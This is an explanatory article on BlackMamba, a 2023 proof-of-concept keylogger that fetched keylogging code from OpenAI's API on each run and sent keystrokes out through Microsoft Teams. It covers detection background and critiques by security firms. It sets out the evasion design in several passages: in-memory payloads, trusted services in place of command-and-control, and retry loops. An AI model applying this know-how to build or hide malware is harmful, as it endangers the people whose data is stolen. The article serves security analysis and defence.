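# BlackMamba: the 2023 proof-of-concept keylogger that had a language model write its malicious code

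## Background: malware that changes its code and the software that looks for it

BlackMamba was a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a person types. Unusually, it requested its keylogging code from a large language model (LLM), a model trained to write text and code, each time it ran. Jeff Sims of the security company HYAS built it as a proof of concept, to show that such a program was possible and not for use in attacks, and HYAS published it in March 2023. HYAS called this kind of malware "virtually undetectable" by the security products of the time. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) and other press reports repeated the claim, but critics such as Kevin Henson of IBM replied that defenders had seen BlackMamba's ideas before.

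### Fingerprints and behaviour

Security software recognises malicious programs in two main ways. Signature detection compares a program's code with fingerprints or patterns taken from known malware. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does, whatever its code looks like.

The strictest signature is a hash, a short value computed from the whole contents of a file. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, so a hash matches only exact copies of that file. Looser signatures describe a sequence of bytes, or a combination of features, that several versions of a program share. They catch more malware but also flag more harmless programs. The security company Field Effect reports that a competitor's product once mistook Field Effect's own software for a trojan because of a single badly written byte pattern.

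Suppose two students each write a program that records the keys they press on their own computer. One writes a single long routine, while the other splits the job into a dozen small functions, uses different names and stores the text in another format. The two files have different hashes and may share no distinctive run of bytes, so a signature made from one probably won't match the other. But both programs have to get the keystrokes from the operating system, which offers only a limited number of ways to do this. If both students chose the same method, their programs make the same kind of request and leave the same traces, so one rule that detects that request will catch both.

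Field Effect says that the list of keylogging techniques is largely finite, and that once a product can detect one of them, rewriting the code around it makes no difference. But the product needs a working rule for that technique. If the students had used different techniques, the defender might have needed two rules, and Field Effect acknowledges that some techniques appear on no public list.

Behaviour is also more ambiguous than a hash, because legitimate programs can act like malware. A shortcut manager, for example, legitimately responds to keys pressed in other programs. Field Effect calls such overlap perhaps the most irritating part of building a detector. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested two simple rules for finding unapproved AI agents on office computers, based on behaviour such as holding a connection to a remote service and running commands. Both rules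 also flagged all the "behavioural twins" in the test, which were programs built the same way that connected to a non-AI service. The test was small and concerned office software, but malware detectors face the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms.

Antivirus software still uses signatures because they are fast, use few of the machine's resources, and work very well against known malware. In *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, written for US federal agencies, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) found antivirus software highly effective against known malware but much less effective against malware tailored to a victim. They recommended combining several detection techniques so that at least one might detect the malicious behaviour.

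### What EDR adds

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that monitors activity on a computer, raises alerts and can stop programs. An endpoint is any device on a network, such as a laptop, phone or server. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memo from the White House budget office, defined EDR as continuous real-time monitoring and collection of data from endpoints, combined with rule-based automated analysis and response. The memo, issued seventeen months before BlackMamba, listed polymorphic malware among the threats that made EDR necessary. The code of such malware changes from copy to copy or run to run while its function stays the same.

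In a typical system, a small program on each machine records which programs started which others, which files changed, and which outside addresses the machine contacted. The program checks these events against rules describing known patterns of attack, and can trigger an alert or end a program immediately. It also sends its records to a central server, where analysts can search across thousands of machines and connect events that look harmless individually. Field Effect mentions least-frequency analysis, which ranks rare events first. A program that runs on only one laptop out of ten thousand is worth investigating even if it matches no rule.

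The central half matters when judging a claim that an attack "raised no alert", because an attack can show nothing on the victim's screen and still leave a record on the server, which an analyst or a slower automated search picks up later. Young's memo required agencies to consolidate and keep their endpoint data for this kind of analysis, and to give the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, access to their EDR systems so that it could hunt for threats. According to Field Effect, EDR makers constantly trade off false alarms, machine speed and data volume, and endpoints perform better when they send less data. Products therefore differ in what their makers have chosen to record.

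### Polymorphic and metamorphic code

Malware authors began disguising their code from signatures decades before language models could write code. They most need to hide the payload, the part of a malicious program that does the harm rather than delivering or starting it. A simple disguise is to encrypt the payload with a different key in each copy and attach a short routine that decrypts it when the program runs. The encrypted payload then looks different in every copy, but the decryption routine stays the same, so defenders can write a signature for the routine instead. Polymorphic viruses vary the routine as well, as Mark Washburn's 1260 virus did in 1990.

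The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2005 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling* distinguishes between polymorphic and metamorphic viruses, though later usage has blurred the difference. It defines a polymorphic virus as one that uses encryption to change its appearance while its underlying code stays the same, and a metamorphic virus as one that changes the code itself. For example, a metamorphic virus might add useless instructions to its source code or reorder its parts, before a compiler turns the altered source into a program that looks fundamentally different from the previous one.

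Polymorphic malware in the strict sense has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, and a scanner can then match the familiar code. Metamorphic malware has no constant body underneath for a scanner to match. In 2005, NIST judged that antivirus products generally coped well with polymorphism, but that metamorphism was still emerging and could be considerably harder for them. A metamorphic Windows virus called Simile had already appeared in 2002.

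By these definitions, "metamorphic" fits BlackMamba better. In a passage quoted in eSecurity Planet's *BlackMamba PoC Malware Uses AI to Avoid Detection*, Sims described a harmless-looking program that contacted OpenAI's API (an interface through which programs send requests to a hosted language model) and received newly written keylogging code on every run. This is rewriting rather than re-encryption of a fixed payload. The fit is not exact, though, because a classic metamorphic virus carries its own rewriting machinery and changes that too, while BlackMamba's outer program stayed the same and the rewriting happened on OpenAI's server.

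Sims nonetheless called the result "truly polymorphic", and most of the field uses the term just as loosely. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives "metamorphic" as another name for polymorphic code in its entry *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024). In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) explain the strict distinction in a footnote and grant that code variants from a language model may be closer to metamorphic, but still use "polymorphism" for them. The loose usage does little harm as long as readers remember that a judgment about old-style polymorphism, such as NIST's, does not necessarily apply to code that a model writes afresh.

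Malware that changes its code was in wide use well before 2023. Conficker, a worm that infected Windows machines around the world, used polymorphic components in 2009, and Field Effect also cites FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, as an example from 2018. In 2013, Souppaya and Scarfone described much the same problem that BlackMamba poses. They wrote about toolkits, some for sale and some free, that let unskilled attackers produce customised malware through a friendly interface. They thought it unsurprising that security controls based largely on signatures could not keep up with attackers who could send each victim a unique attack.

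MITRE ATT&CK still recommends detection based on behaviour and machine learning, which it considers more effective against polymorphic code than traditional signature matching. It also suggests watching for the mutation itself, such as a program file or script that keeps changing between runs. Checking files for changes would be less useful against code that exists only in memory, as BlackMamba's keylogging code did, but running in memory would not hide what the code did.

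### Command and control

Most malware needs instructions after it arrives. An attacker sends these instructions, or code, through a server or channel called command and control (C2). The same channel often carries stolen data out of the victim's machine, which is called exfiltration. MITRE ATT&CK lists C2 as a separate stage of an attack and documents dozens of techniques for it.

Defenders look for this traffic because it can reveal an infection however well the code is hidden. A computer that contacts a server known to belong to attackers is very likely infected, and blocking the server may stop the attack. Souppaya and Scarfone give the example of a worm that fetches further malware from one of five outside machines. A single firewall rule blocking those five addresses protects everyone behind the firewall, even if no scanner can detect the worm yet. Defenders can sometimes take over the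 channel and cut the attacker off altogether. If they have no list of bad addresses, they can record a network's normal traffic and investigate large departures from it.

Attackers know all this and try to make their traffic resemble ordinary traffic. MITRE ATT&CK notes that some relay their messages through popular web services, where a connection stands out less because the victim's colleagues probably use the same services every day. HYAS similarly emphasized that BlackMamba had no C2 server, since its new code came from OpenAI, a reputable company with many legitimate customers. Whether that counts as having no C2 depends partly on the definition. The attacker did not run OpenAI's server, but code still reached the malware from outside, over a connection that a defender could log or block.

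### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it attracted attention partly because it could write working code from a plain description. OpenAI had added filters meant to block harmful requests, and security researchers soon began testing what ChatGPT would produce despite them.

An attacker can use a language model to write malware beforehand and then distribute the finished program like any other. This may make malware cheaper to produce or let less skilled people make it, but signatures can detect the finished file as easily as one written by a person. LLM-enabled malware instead queries a language model while it runs, so at least some of its code does not exist until the program is already on the victim's machine.

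CyberArk Labs, the research group of the security company CyberArk, proposed a design of this kind in January 2023. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* reported that the proof of concept took the researchers weeks. The program that would land on the victim's machine carried an interpreter, which is software that runs code directly from text, and would periodically query ChatGPT for a new module to do some particular job, such as finding files or encrypting them. CyberArk also had the model rewrite one function several times, and the versions did the same job by different internal steps. (The sample code that CyberArk published in fact called a related OpenAI model. OpenAI did not open ChatGPT itself to other programs until March.)

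A language model's code does not always work, and the model could not test it. CyberArk's design therefore used a C2 server to check the code. In its main example, ransomware, the malware would first run a newly delivered encryption function on a test file with known contents and send the result to the server, which would try to decrypt it. If that succeeded, the server would instruct the malware to proceed; otherwise, the malware would request another function and repeat the test. This made the design more reliable but also more exposed to detection, since every new piece of code required traffic to the attacker's own server as well as to OpenAI.

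CyberArk wrote that such malware could easily evade security products with very little effort or investment by the attacker, and ITPro reported that it went undetected by "most anti-malware products". The reasoning is strongest for signature-based scanners, which have little to match if the file on disk contains no malicious code. CyberArk gave no detection rates to show how well the malware evaded other kinds of detection. Ransomware that gets its encryption code from a model still has to open and overwrite the victim's files, which is the sort of activity behavioural tools are designed to detect. The weeks of work also seem somewhat at odds with "very little effort", although anyone who copied the finished design would presumably need less.

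CyberArk's work was a laboratory demonstration, but it still caused alarm. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate ChatGPT's Ability to Generate Evasive Polymorphic Malware*, an entry with machine-written text in a public monitor of AI incidents, classed it as an incident that had harmed property and communities. HYAS published BlackMamba in March, less than two months after CyberArk's design. BlackMamba kept the request to a language model at run time but dropped the C2 server.

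## The demonstration: what HYAS built, tested and claimed

Jeff Sims built BlackMamba while he was principal security engineer at HYAS. HYAS (2023) announced it on March 7 with a blog post by Sims, *BlackMamba: Using AI to Generate Polymorphic Malware*, and a longer white paper. Like a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail, the two documents can establish that something happened once, but not how often the same thing would happen elsewhere or what caused it.

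Sims combined two ideas. The first was to do without a C2 channel. In its post, republished by CISO2CISO's *New Threats Emerging*, HYAS described malware that was automated enough to work without an attacker's instructions and would send stolen data back through an ordinary, harmless service. The second was to have a language model write new variants of the malicious code so that detection software would not recognise them. CyberArk's design already used the second idea but still relied on a C2 server.

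### One run, from start to finish

The demonstration starts when a victim opens the file. HYAS assumed that an attacker would deliver the file by the usual methods, such as a link in an email, and BlackMamba added nothing new to this step. Sims packaged the outer program as a single file that could run without extra software.

The outer program contains no keylogging code. When it starts, it sends a stored request to OpenAI's API. The model writes a keylogging routine, which the API returns as text and the program runs as code inside its own process. The routine stays in memory and records what the victim types, which may include passwords and credit card numbers. BlackMamba then sends the keystrokes to an attacker-controlled channel in Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat service. If no data arrives, the program requests new code and tries again.

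The retry mattered because the generated code sometimes failed. It could stop with an error, or run but record nothing. The author of an ordinary keylogger fixes such a mistake once before distributing the program, but BlackMamba ran the risk again each time it started. HYAS's *EyeSpy* (2023), a white paper on BlackMamba's successor, describes this method of generating and running code as powerful but "inherently error-prone". BlackMamba checked only whether any keystrokes came through, which was cruder than CyberArk's test of each new function.

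### What changed between runs

BlackMamba rewrote itself only in a loose sense, because the payload changed but the outer program and its stored requests were the same every time. In an interview that VPNMentora reposted, Sims said that malware of this type could hold many different capabilities "in the executable as benign text prompts". A scanner may well fail to flag an unfamiliar prompt. But a defender with one copy of BlackMamba could write a signature for the prompt or the program around it, as defenders did for the decryption routines of encrypted viruses.

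It is also unclear how much the payloads varied. The post gives no measure of the differences between versions, and every version had the same purpose because the request was the same each time.

HYAS gave a second reason why security software might miss BlackMamba. It argued that an attacker could combine several actions that products normally catch in a way unusual enough that a product's machine-learning model would not classify the pattern as malicious. It added that an AI system in charge of an attack might choose methods "highly atypical" of human attackers.

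That does not describe BlackMamba very well, though it may be true of some future malware. Sims decided that the program would fetch code from OpenAI, run it in memory and send the results through Teams. This combination was the same in every run, and the model wrote only the keylogging routine. If the unusual combination allowed the program to evade the security product, a handwritten keylogger in the same outer program might have evaded it too, and the language model would have been unnecessary.

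### What "no command and control" meant

BlackMamba split up the usual work of a C2 server. OpenAI's service supplied the code, Teams carried the data out, and Sims wrote the orders into the program beforehand. HYAS's full claim was that BlackMamba worked without C2 infrastructure "to deliver or verify the malicious keylogger functionality", which is narrower than saying that it had no C2 at all. The narrower claim is accurate because the attacker ran no server for either purpose. But the attacker did control the Teams channel, and MITRE ATT&CK counts relaying messages through popular web services as C2. By that definition, BlackMamba did use C2 infrastructure, which belonged to OpenAI and Microsoft.

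Using OpenAI's and Microsoft's services helps an attacker because a blocklist of known malicious servers would contain neither, and a company that blocked Teams would interrupt its own employees' work. HYAS also pointed out, in a passage that Dark Reading quoted, that Teams encrypts its traffic, which makes it harder to notice someone using a channel to remove data.

The design also had drawbacks for the attacker, who could not give a running copy new orders. Every copy depended on accounts that OpenAI and Microsoft could close, and if OpenAI closed its account, the outer program would have nothing to run. A traditional attacker whose server goes down can often switch to another, but BlackMamba would have needed a replacement account built in beforehand or a fresh copy on each victim's machine.

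### The test against an EDR product

HYAS reported its test in one sentence of the post. It said it had run BlackMamba "many times" against an "industry leading" EDR product, which it declined to name, with "zero alerts or detections".

The result shifted slightly as others repeated it. eSecurity Planet fairly paraphrased it as the product repeatedly failing to detect the threat. Dark Reading wrote that the tests "often" resulted in zero alerts. This implies that the product sometimes raised an alert, which HYAS did not report, so "often" is probably a slip for "many times". HYAS's *Future-Proofing Cybersecurity*, from later that year, left out the repeated tests and said that BlackMamba had triggered no alerts or detections.

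HYAS did not give the number of runs, and "many" could mean ten or several hundred. If the product had a fixed chance of catching BlackMamba on each run, and the runs were independent, ten runs without an alert would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a product that catches about one run in four. After a hundred such runs, the upper limit would fall to about 3%. Even this overstates what the runs show, because they were not really independent. They used the same outer program against the same product, so if the product had a blind spot for that program, a hundred runs would mostly have repeated the same miss.

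The generated code sometimes failed, and a run in which the keylogging routine crashed immediately would also produce no alert, since the product would have had little to detect. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how many of the runs without an alert captured keystrokes and sent them to Teams.

HYAS did not say how it had configured the EDR product either. Companies can set EDR software to block suspicious programs, raise alerts or only record events, and they can switch individual rules on or off. HYAS also did not say whether anyone later searched the records on the product's central server, where an analyst might have found a little-known program that contacted OpenAI and then began posting to Teams.

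HYAS also did not identify the version of the model that wrote the code. OpenAI has offered many models, and they differ in how often their code works, how much it varies and which requests they refuse. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know both the model version and the name of the EDR product. eSecurity Planet joked that HYAS had been kind not to name the product, but the omission also meant that the manufacturer could not examine its own records and explain publicly what its software had or had not recorded.

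The most serious omission is that HYAS reported no test of the same product, with the same settings, against an ordinary keylogger written by a person. If the product had caught that keylogger and missed BlackMamba, something in Sims's design would explain the difference. If it had missed both, the test would have shown that this product, as configured, was poor at detecting keyloggers, which has little to do with AI. It would also have helped to test a version of BlackMamba whose outer program fetched one fixed keylogging routine from an ordinary web server and ran it in memory in the same way, to isolate the model's contribution. There would be good evidence that the constant rewriting made the difference only if the product caught this version and missed the original.

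This limits what anyone can infer from the lack of alerts, but it is no reason to doubt that the test took place or that the product raised no alerts.

### A modest claim and a strong one

HYAS made two claims about EDR. The weaker one was that EDR and similar automated controls are essential but "not foolproof". One clear miss by a good product is enough to support that, and few people in the security industry would have disputed it beforehand. The stronger claim, that malware like BlackMamba is "virtually undetectable by today's predictive security solutions", needs much more evidence because it covers a whole class of products, and HYAS had reported on only one.

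The two claims often appeared side by side. The page where HYAS distributed the white paper, *BlackMamba Research Whitepaper*, begins by admitting that EDR is not foolproof. It then says that the technique makes it "difficult for EDR to intervene" and, a few lines later, that the technique "runs unimpeded by EDR intervention". The page adds no evidence between the two statements to support the stronger one.

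Press coverage emphasized the claim that BlackMamba could evade security products. Dark Reading's March 8 headline said the attack "Evades Modern EDR Security", and the line beneath it warned that such malware would force a reinvention of security automation. The article quoted the words "not foolproof", but well down the page. Two days later, eSecurity Planet called BlackMamba the latest example of attacks able to evade "even the most sophisticated cybersecurity products". HYAS collected such headlines in its online newsroom, including "ChatGPT Powered Malware Bypasses EDR" from the site System Weakness.

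Later coverage generalised further. The headline of Hill's Tom's Hardware article, *ChatGPT Can Generate Mutating Malware That Evades Modern Security Techniques*, mentions neither BlackMamba nor a test, and presents the result as a fact about ChatGPT. Near the end, Hill noted that the only examples so far were proofs of concept. Dark Reading's article prompted Field Effect to publish its criticism after appearing repeatedly in a LinkedIn feed.

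HYAS had a commercial interest in how people interpreted the result, because evidence that EDR misses attacks was good for its sales. Its main business was information about attackers' servers, which it used to provide protective DNS. Computers use DNS, the internet's directory, to turn a name such as a website's into a numerical address, and a protective service refuses to look up names it associates with attackers. HYAS marketed its product HYAS Protect as a way to block C2 communication and as an addition to a customer's existing security software.

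The interest was not entirely one-sided, though, because BlackMamba would have been awkward for HYAS's own product. A service that blocks attackers' servers has little to block when malware contacts only OpenAI and Microsoft. HYAS acknowledged this in *Future-Proofing Cybersecurity*, where it asked what data it would need to detect malware that does not communicate with C2, and gave that question as a reason for building BlackMamba. This makes it more plausible that the research had a real purpose beyond publicity. But it doesn't supply the missing details of the test, and a company with something to sell had more reason than most to publish them. (HYAS no longer exists as an independent company. threatER (2025) announced on December 11 of that year that it had bought the HYAS Protect assets, and Silent Push (2025) announced four days later that it had acquired HYAS.)

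### EyeSpy and Sims's later views

HYAS published a sequel, EyeSpy, on August 2, 2023. Sims told VPNOverview that it was "a whole different animal" and that the two programs had only "the polymorphism from GPT" in common. BlackMamba always requested a keylogger, whereas EyeSpy first listed the programs running on the computer and had OpenAI's model match them with three kinds of spying: capturing the screen, the clipboard or microphone audio. In HYAS's demonstration, EyeSpy waited until the user began to use Zoom, then requested code to record from the microphone.

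EyeSpy also handled faulty code better than BlackMamba. When a routine failed, EyeSpy sent it back to the model with the error message for correction, and repeated this until the code ran. BlackMamba could only repeat its request, which might not produce better code.

HYAS called EyeSpy a "cognitive threat agent" that could reason, choose its own targets and decide on a strategy. According to the white paper, however, Sims had written the three kinds of spying into the program in advance, and the model only chose which of them suited each application. HYAS had considered letting the model propose malicious actions, but noted that this would make the results less predictable and specific data harder to capture.

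The claims about evading detection were stronger for EyeSpy than for BlackMamba, though the evidence was weaker. SecurityInfoWatch's *HYAS unveils EyeSpy Proof of Concept* (2023), a press release, called EyeSpy an ever-present threat "that evades detection", and *Future-Proofing Cybersecurity* called it "capable of infiltrating every single EDR and XDR on the planet". (XDR products combine data from endpoints with data from other sources, such as networks and email.) HYAS had reported testing BlackMamba against one product. The EyeSpy white paper reports no such test and instead argues that EyeSpy's design helps it avoid detection, because it writes its malicious code only while running and leaves little on the disk.

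HYAS also left EyeSpy unfinished on purpose. It wrote that neither program was a complete solution, and that it had built enough to understand the attack but not enough for a thief to use. It cited EternalBlue, a hacking tool that leaked from the US National Security Agency, as a warning. In *EyeSpy Proof-of-Concept*, the company says it held back parts that might serve as a manual. This was a responsible decision, but it left nobody with a finished program to check the claim about every security product in the world.

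In a later interview with VPNOverview, while still at HYAS, Sims said the field was divided between those who shared his view and those who saw AI as "mere hype, fearmongering, or even snake oil". He argued that attackers were already using advanced AI, and predicted that attacks would become too fast and complex for people to handle without machines.

Sims had moved to Infoblox, another company that sells DNS-based security, by the time he spoke at SecTor, a Canadian security conference, in 2025. In his talk, *The Apex Adversary*, he said that the "first wave of AI-driven malware is here" (Sims, 2025). He grouped BlackMamba and EyeSpy with LameHug, malware he attributed to the hacking group APT28, because all three send a stored prompt to a model and execute the reply. Most of the talk concerned a hypothetical future attacker that would combine such malware with AI systems for surveillance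 and planning. Sims (2026) described this as "not a call to panic" but an exercise in "grounded foresight", a more careful tone than HYAS had used in 2023.

His underlying argument had changed less. Infoblox's *Rethinking Patient Zero Security*, the announcement of a webinar he co-presented in February 2026, says attackers can now use AI to change their techniques too quickly for defences built from earlier incidents to keep up. Its proposed remedy includes "behavior-based strategies", which would make little sense if malware that constantly rewrites its code could also hide its behaviour.

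## The industry's answer: expert criticism and a counter-demonstration

HYAS never set out its case against EDR as a formal argument, but its claims amount to three premises and a conclusion:

1. BlackMamba's keylogging code is new on every run, so security software cannot recognise it.
2. The code comes from OpenAI and the stolen keystrokes leave through Microsoft Teams, so the traffic looks like ordinary office traffic.
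3. The keylogging code stays in memory, so a scanner finds no malicious file on the disk.
4. Therefore, EDR cannot stop BlackMamba.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if EDR has no other way to notice a keylogger. But EDR also monitors what programs do, and much of the criticism is based on this. Critics also addressed each premise.

### New code on every run

Field Effect published the most detailed reply on March 23, 2023, sixteen days after HYAS's announcement. A later version of the page shows only a November 2024 date, which makes the criticism look more like hindsight than it was. Matt Holland, the company's founder and chief executive, wrote the reply and credited thirteen contributors. Holland began his career at CSE, a Canadian intelligence agency, and later co-founded a company that supplied hacking tools to governments, so he had experience both building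 and detecting malware.

Holland described malware as a set of techniques combined for a harmful purpose, and compared it to an aeroplane whose wings are its techniques. Someone can repaint the plane, enlarge the wings and add many wheels, but anyone who sees the wings will still recognise it as a plane. By this comparison, rewriting a keylogger changes its appearance but leaves its techniques recognisable.

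Field Effect said that variations in technique "don't really matter". That seems too dismissive, since a product needs a rule for each technique that the model might use. But the model probably did not vary its techniques much. Sims told CSO Online in 2023 that the prompt writer's creativity and the quality of the model's training data limited BlackMamba's polymorphism. BlackMamba's prompt was the same every time, and a model trained largely on public code is likely to reproduce well-known techniques, which defenders are most likely to cover.

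HYAS was therefore right that constant rewriting defeats fingerprints of the keylogging code. It gave no evidence that the rewriting also hid the keylogging.

### Trusted services

SentinelOne, which sells EDR software, also responded in March 2023, writing in *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* that defenders had understood all of these challenges for years. Attackers had already used the text-sharing site Pastebin, the file-storage service Dropbox, and Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services to hide their traffic among that of legitimate users.

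Stephen Blystone of Intrusion, a network security company, took the threat more seriously. *Should You Worry About ChatGPT-Generated Malware?* (Blystone, 2023) answered "yes, absolutely". Blystone accepted that a product that judges connections by the destination's reputation would allow traffic to OpenAI and Teams, but thought a defender could still catch such malware at three points. The first was delivery, since attackers usually host malware on a site that is either known to be malicious or completely new, and security products can block both. The others were the request to OpenAI and the message to Teams. A company could record its outgoing connections to language models and chat services and check whether each had a legitimate business purpose.

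Field Effect likewise thought the contact with OpenAI would be "noteworthy" but not conclusive. The contact would be more suspicious if it came from a program without a digital signature identifying its publisher, or from one that had never behaved this way on that machine.

A connection to OpenAI is more suspicious when few harmless programs make one. In March 2023, when OpenAI had only just opened ChatGPT to other programs, an unknown program that contacted OpenAI would have stood out on most office computers. Much more ordinary software now uses language models, so the same connection is weaker evidence that a program is malicious. HYAS's premise that such a connection would look ordinary may therefore be stronger today than when HYAS put it forward. But even an ordinary-looking connection leaves a record, which an analyst can compare with whatever else the program did.

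### Code held in memory

Attackers have long preferred to keep malicious code off the disk, because some security measures mainly monitor what programs write there. SentinelOne said that it and several other EDR makers could see what such code did, and that keeping it in memory "will not evade a good endpoint security solution". It gave no figures to support this, and its claim covers only "good" products, so others may miss the code.

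Field Effect noted that scanners can also search memory directly, so BlackMamba did leave something to scan. But searching memory for known patterns has the same weakness against newly written code as searching the disk, so a security product would still have to rely mainly on monitoring behaviour.

Holland was less reassuring about behavioural detection in a second post, in November 2024. He had led teams that wrote memory-only malware for intelligence agencies, and it produced few of the events that endpoint products usually record. This made him sceptical of any company that claimed to "detect and block all malware". Field Effect also recorded almost 56 million events in an hour on an idle Windows machine with no extra software. At 100 bytes per event, a hundred such machines would produce more than 85 terabytes a week, far too much to send to a central server. EDR makers therefore have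 to choose which events to examine, and they can choose the wrong ones.

But BlackMamba left many more traces than the malware Holland had worked on. It arrived as an ordinary program file, ran as an ordinary program and opened connections to two outside services. Only the keylogging routine was confined to memory.

### Questions about the test

Field Effect wrote that in real use "even the most basic EDRs" would detect or block several of BlackMamba's actions. It expected a product to notice the unusual network traffic, and also the keylogging if the product knew the technique. It also expected BlackMamba to run into trouble before any keylogging began, because many products first check whether a program is unsigned, new to the machine or unknown everywhere else. Holland thought this check was arguably the best first layer of defence. HYAS's scenario had largely skipped the difficult step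 of getting malware installed and running on a protected computer.

Field Effect asked why an industry-leading product had raised no alert if a basic one would have caught BlackMamba. It wanted to know whether HYAS had used a full licence or a trial version, because trial versions sometimes lack features. EDR makers suspect that malware authors use trials to test their work. Some companies charge extra for their more capable modules even with a full licence, so Field Effect also asked which features were switched on. Its other question was whether the detection rules were up to date.

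It then asked whether human analysts were monitoring the product's central server, which it considered an essential part of EDR. It also asked whether the tester had started BlackMamba manually with administrator rights. If so, the product might have classified the activity as a legitimate programmer's work, and the result would be due more to the tester's existing trusted status than to AI.

Its last question was how the product had responded to the original, handwritten keylogger. HYAS answered none of these questions in its post, and Field Effect called the experiment a "definitively insufficient test case" for the claim that such malware was virtually undetectable.

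Field Effect admitted that its own explanation was a "gut feeling" without evidence. It suspected that the product did not recognise the keylogging technique, was out of date, lacked a full licence, or had sent useful records to a server that nobody checked. Any of these would explain the result without involving the language model. But Field Effect did not report testing BlackMamba. Its list of what a basic EDR would catch rests on Holland's considerable experience, and some items apply only under certain conditions.

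Holland called BlackMamba "actually quite cool" and encouraged HYAS to continue, since anyone who really found the limits of EDR would push the whole industry to improve. He thought the most interesting part of BlackMamba was its use of a language model to rewrite code on the victim's machine, but that this mattered least to whether the malware would work.

### SentinelOne's video test

Unlike the other critics, SentinelOne ran an experiment. In a video dated March 16, 2023, SentinelOne (2023) asked ChatGPT for a program that would record keystrokes and delete Windows' backup copies of a user's files. A person copied the code into a file and packaged it as a standalone program. When SentinelOne launched the program, its product Singularity Endpoint detected and stopped it. The company concluded that "malicious code is malicious code", whatever its source.

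SentinelOne's video shows that code from ChatGPT has no special ability to escape detection. This was worth showing in March 2023, when headlines suggested otherwise. But HYAS's claim was about code generated while the program was running, which SentinelOne did not test.

SentinelOne described a "BlackMamba-style attack" as one in which the attacker requests code from ChatGPT and then packages it for delivery. BlackMamba reversed that order, because Sims packaged a program that contained no keylogging code and requested it only after starting. SentinelOne's file already contained the malicious code instead of getting it from OpenAI, so a scanner could have examined the code before it ran. The code was also the same on every run. The experiment therefore did not test the premises about new code and code held only in memory, and SentinelOne's description does not mention sending anything through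 Teams.

Deleting backups made the result still harder to interpret. Ransomware often deletes them so that victims cannot restore their files, and few ordinary programs have a reason to, so deletion is one of the easier actions for an EDR product to treat as hostile. BlackMamba did not delete backups. SentinelOne did not say which action had triggered the detection. If the deletion triggered it, the product might have allowed a program that only recorded keystrokes.

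A better test would have used a program that, like BlackMamba, requested its code at run time and did not delete backups, and would have run it many times. SentinelOne could then have reported how often the keylogger worked, how often the product stopped it and at what point. An outside tester would also have helped, since SentinelOne chose the program, the settings and the product, and had an obvious preference about the outcome. HYAS's test had a similar problem, though HYAS preferred the opposite outcome. Each company reported the result that suited it, and outsiders could not fully check either experiment.

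The two results are compatible. SentinelOne's product stopped a program that differed from BlackMamba in several important ways, and an unnamed product raised no alert about BlackMamba itself. No one outside HYAS knows which product that was, so it could even have been SentinelOne's.

### IBM's doubts about the attacker's motives

By 2024, some critics were asking why an attacker would bother with a program like BlackMamba. Kosinski gathered the views of several specialists at X-Force, IBM's security research and response group, in *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*. Ruben Boonen, who worked on simulated attacks against IBM's clients, had yet to see a demonstration of AI doing something that was impossible without it. After looking at the technical details of BlackMamba and EyeSpy, he did not think either would succeed in one of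 those attacks.

Kevin Henson, who led X-Force's malware analysis, said defenders had already met malware that hid in memory and changed its code. Some malware authors, for example, used tools that generated different code patterns each time they built a program. Henson also argued that a model's code would be less complex than a human author's because the model learns from existing code.

The point about quality depended on the models of the time and is weaker now. In September 2025, Holland wrote that AI was changing how programmers worked across the industry. One of Field Effect's developers had run an openly available model on a laptop and judged its work about three-quarters as good as that of Claude, a leading commercial model. BlackMamba also never needed complex code, only a short keylogging routine that worked. A better model would have produced fewer routines that failed, but any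 working routine would still have had to capture keystrokes.

Golo Mühr, another X-Force analyst, argued that malware authors, like other software developers, adopt a new technology when it gives them a decent return on the effort. Few ordinary applications had AI built into them in 2024, and Mühr expected it to become common in malware once it was common in software generally. Kosinski cited two precedents from X-Force's research. Ransomware became a widespread threat only after companies had fully adopted Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers on a network. Cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, came only after cryptocurrency and rented cloud computing.

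BlackMamba was a poor choice for an attacker by this standard. Its code sometimes failed, and it depended on an account that OpenAI could close. Its advantage was code that signatures could not match, which Field Effect said existing tools could already provide without AI. Such malware becomes more worthwhile as models become cheaper and more reliable, and as more companies allow their software to contact those models. Mühr's argument was a reason to expect it later, and Boonen also said that defenders would need to take it more seriously if models kept improving at the same rate.

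Kosinski reported in 2024 that researchers, including those at IBM's X-Force, had found no evidence of attackers using AI to generate new malware in real attacks. Early in 2026, however, X-Force found that a criminal group had used a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a machine) in a ransomware attack, and that a language model had probably written it. Mühr's report for IBM, *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, calls the program "mediocre at best" but warns defenders against underestimating the time that AI saves attackers. Mühr's colleague Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp told IT Brew that the mediocrity was "likely temporary" (*AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says*, 2026).

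### What HYAS could say in reply

Much of the criticism is that BlackMamba's parts were old. HYAS could accept this and still ask whether real products catch them. Phishing emails are old too, and people still open them. Defenders have had time to prepare for a familiar idea, but a particular product, with the settings a customer has chosen, may still miss it.

Known techniques may also be harder to detect in a new combination. A product might, for example, score each event and raise an alert when a program's total passes a threshold. An unfamiliar program might add a few points, and connections to OpenAI and Teams almost none. If the product also scores the keylogging too low, the total stays below the threshold even though the product has recorded everything the program did. HYAS made a similar argument, that an unusual combination of actions could confuse a product's machine-learning model.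 Field Effect answered that combinations and their order should not matter to an EDR team with any experience of attacking systems, but added that not every team has such experience.

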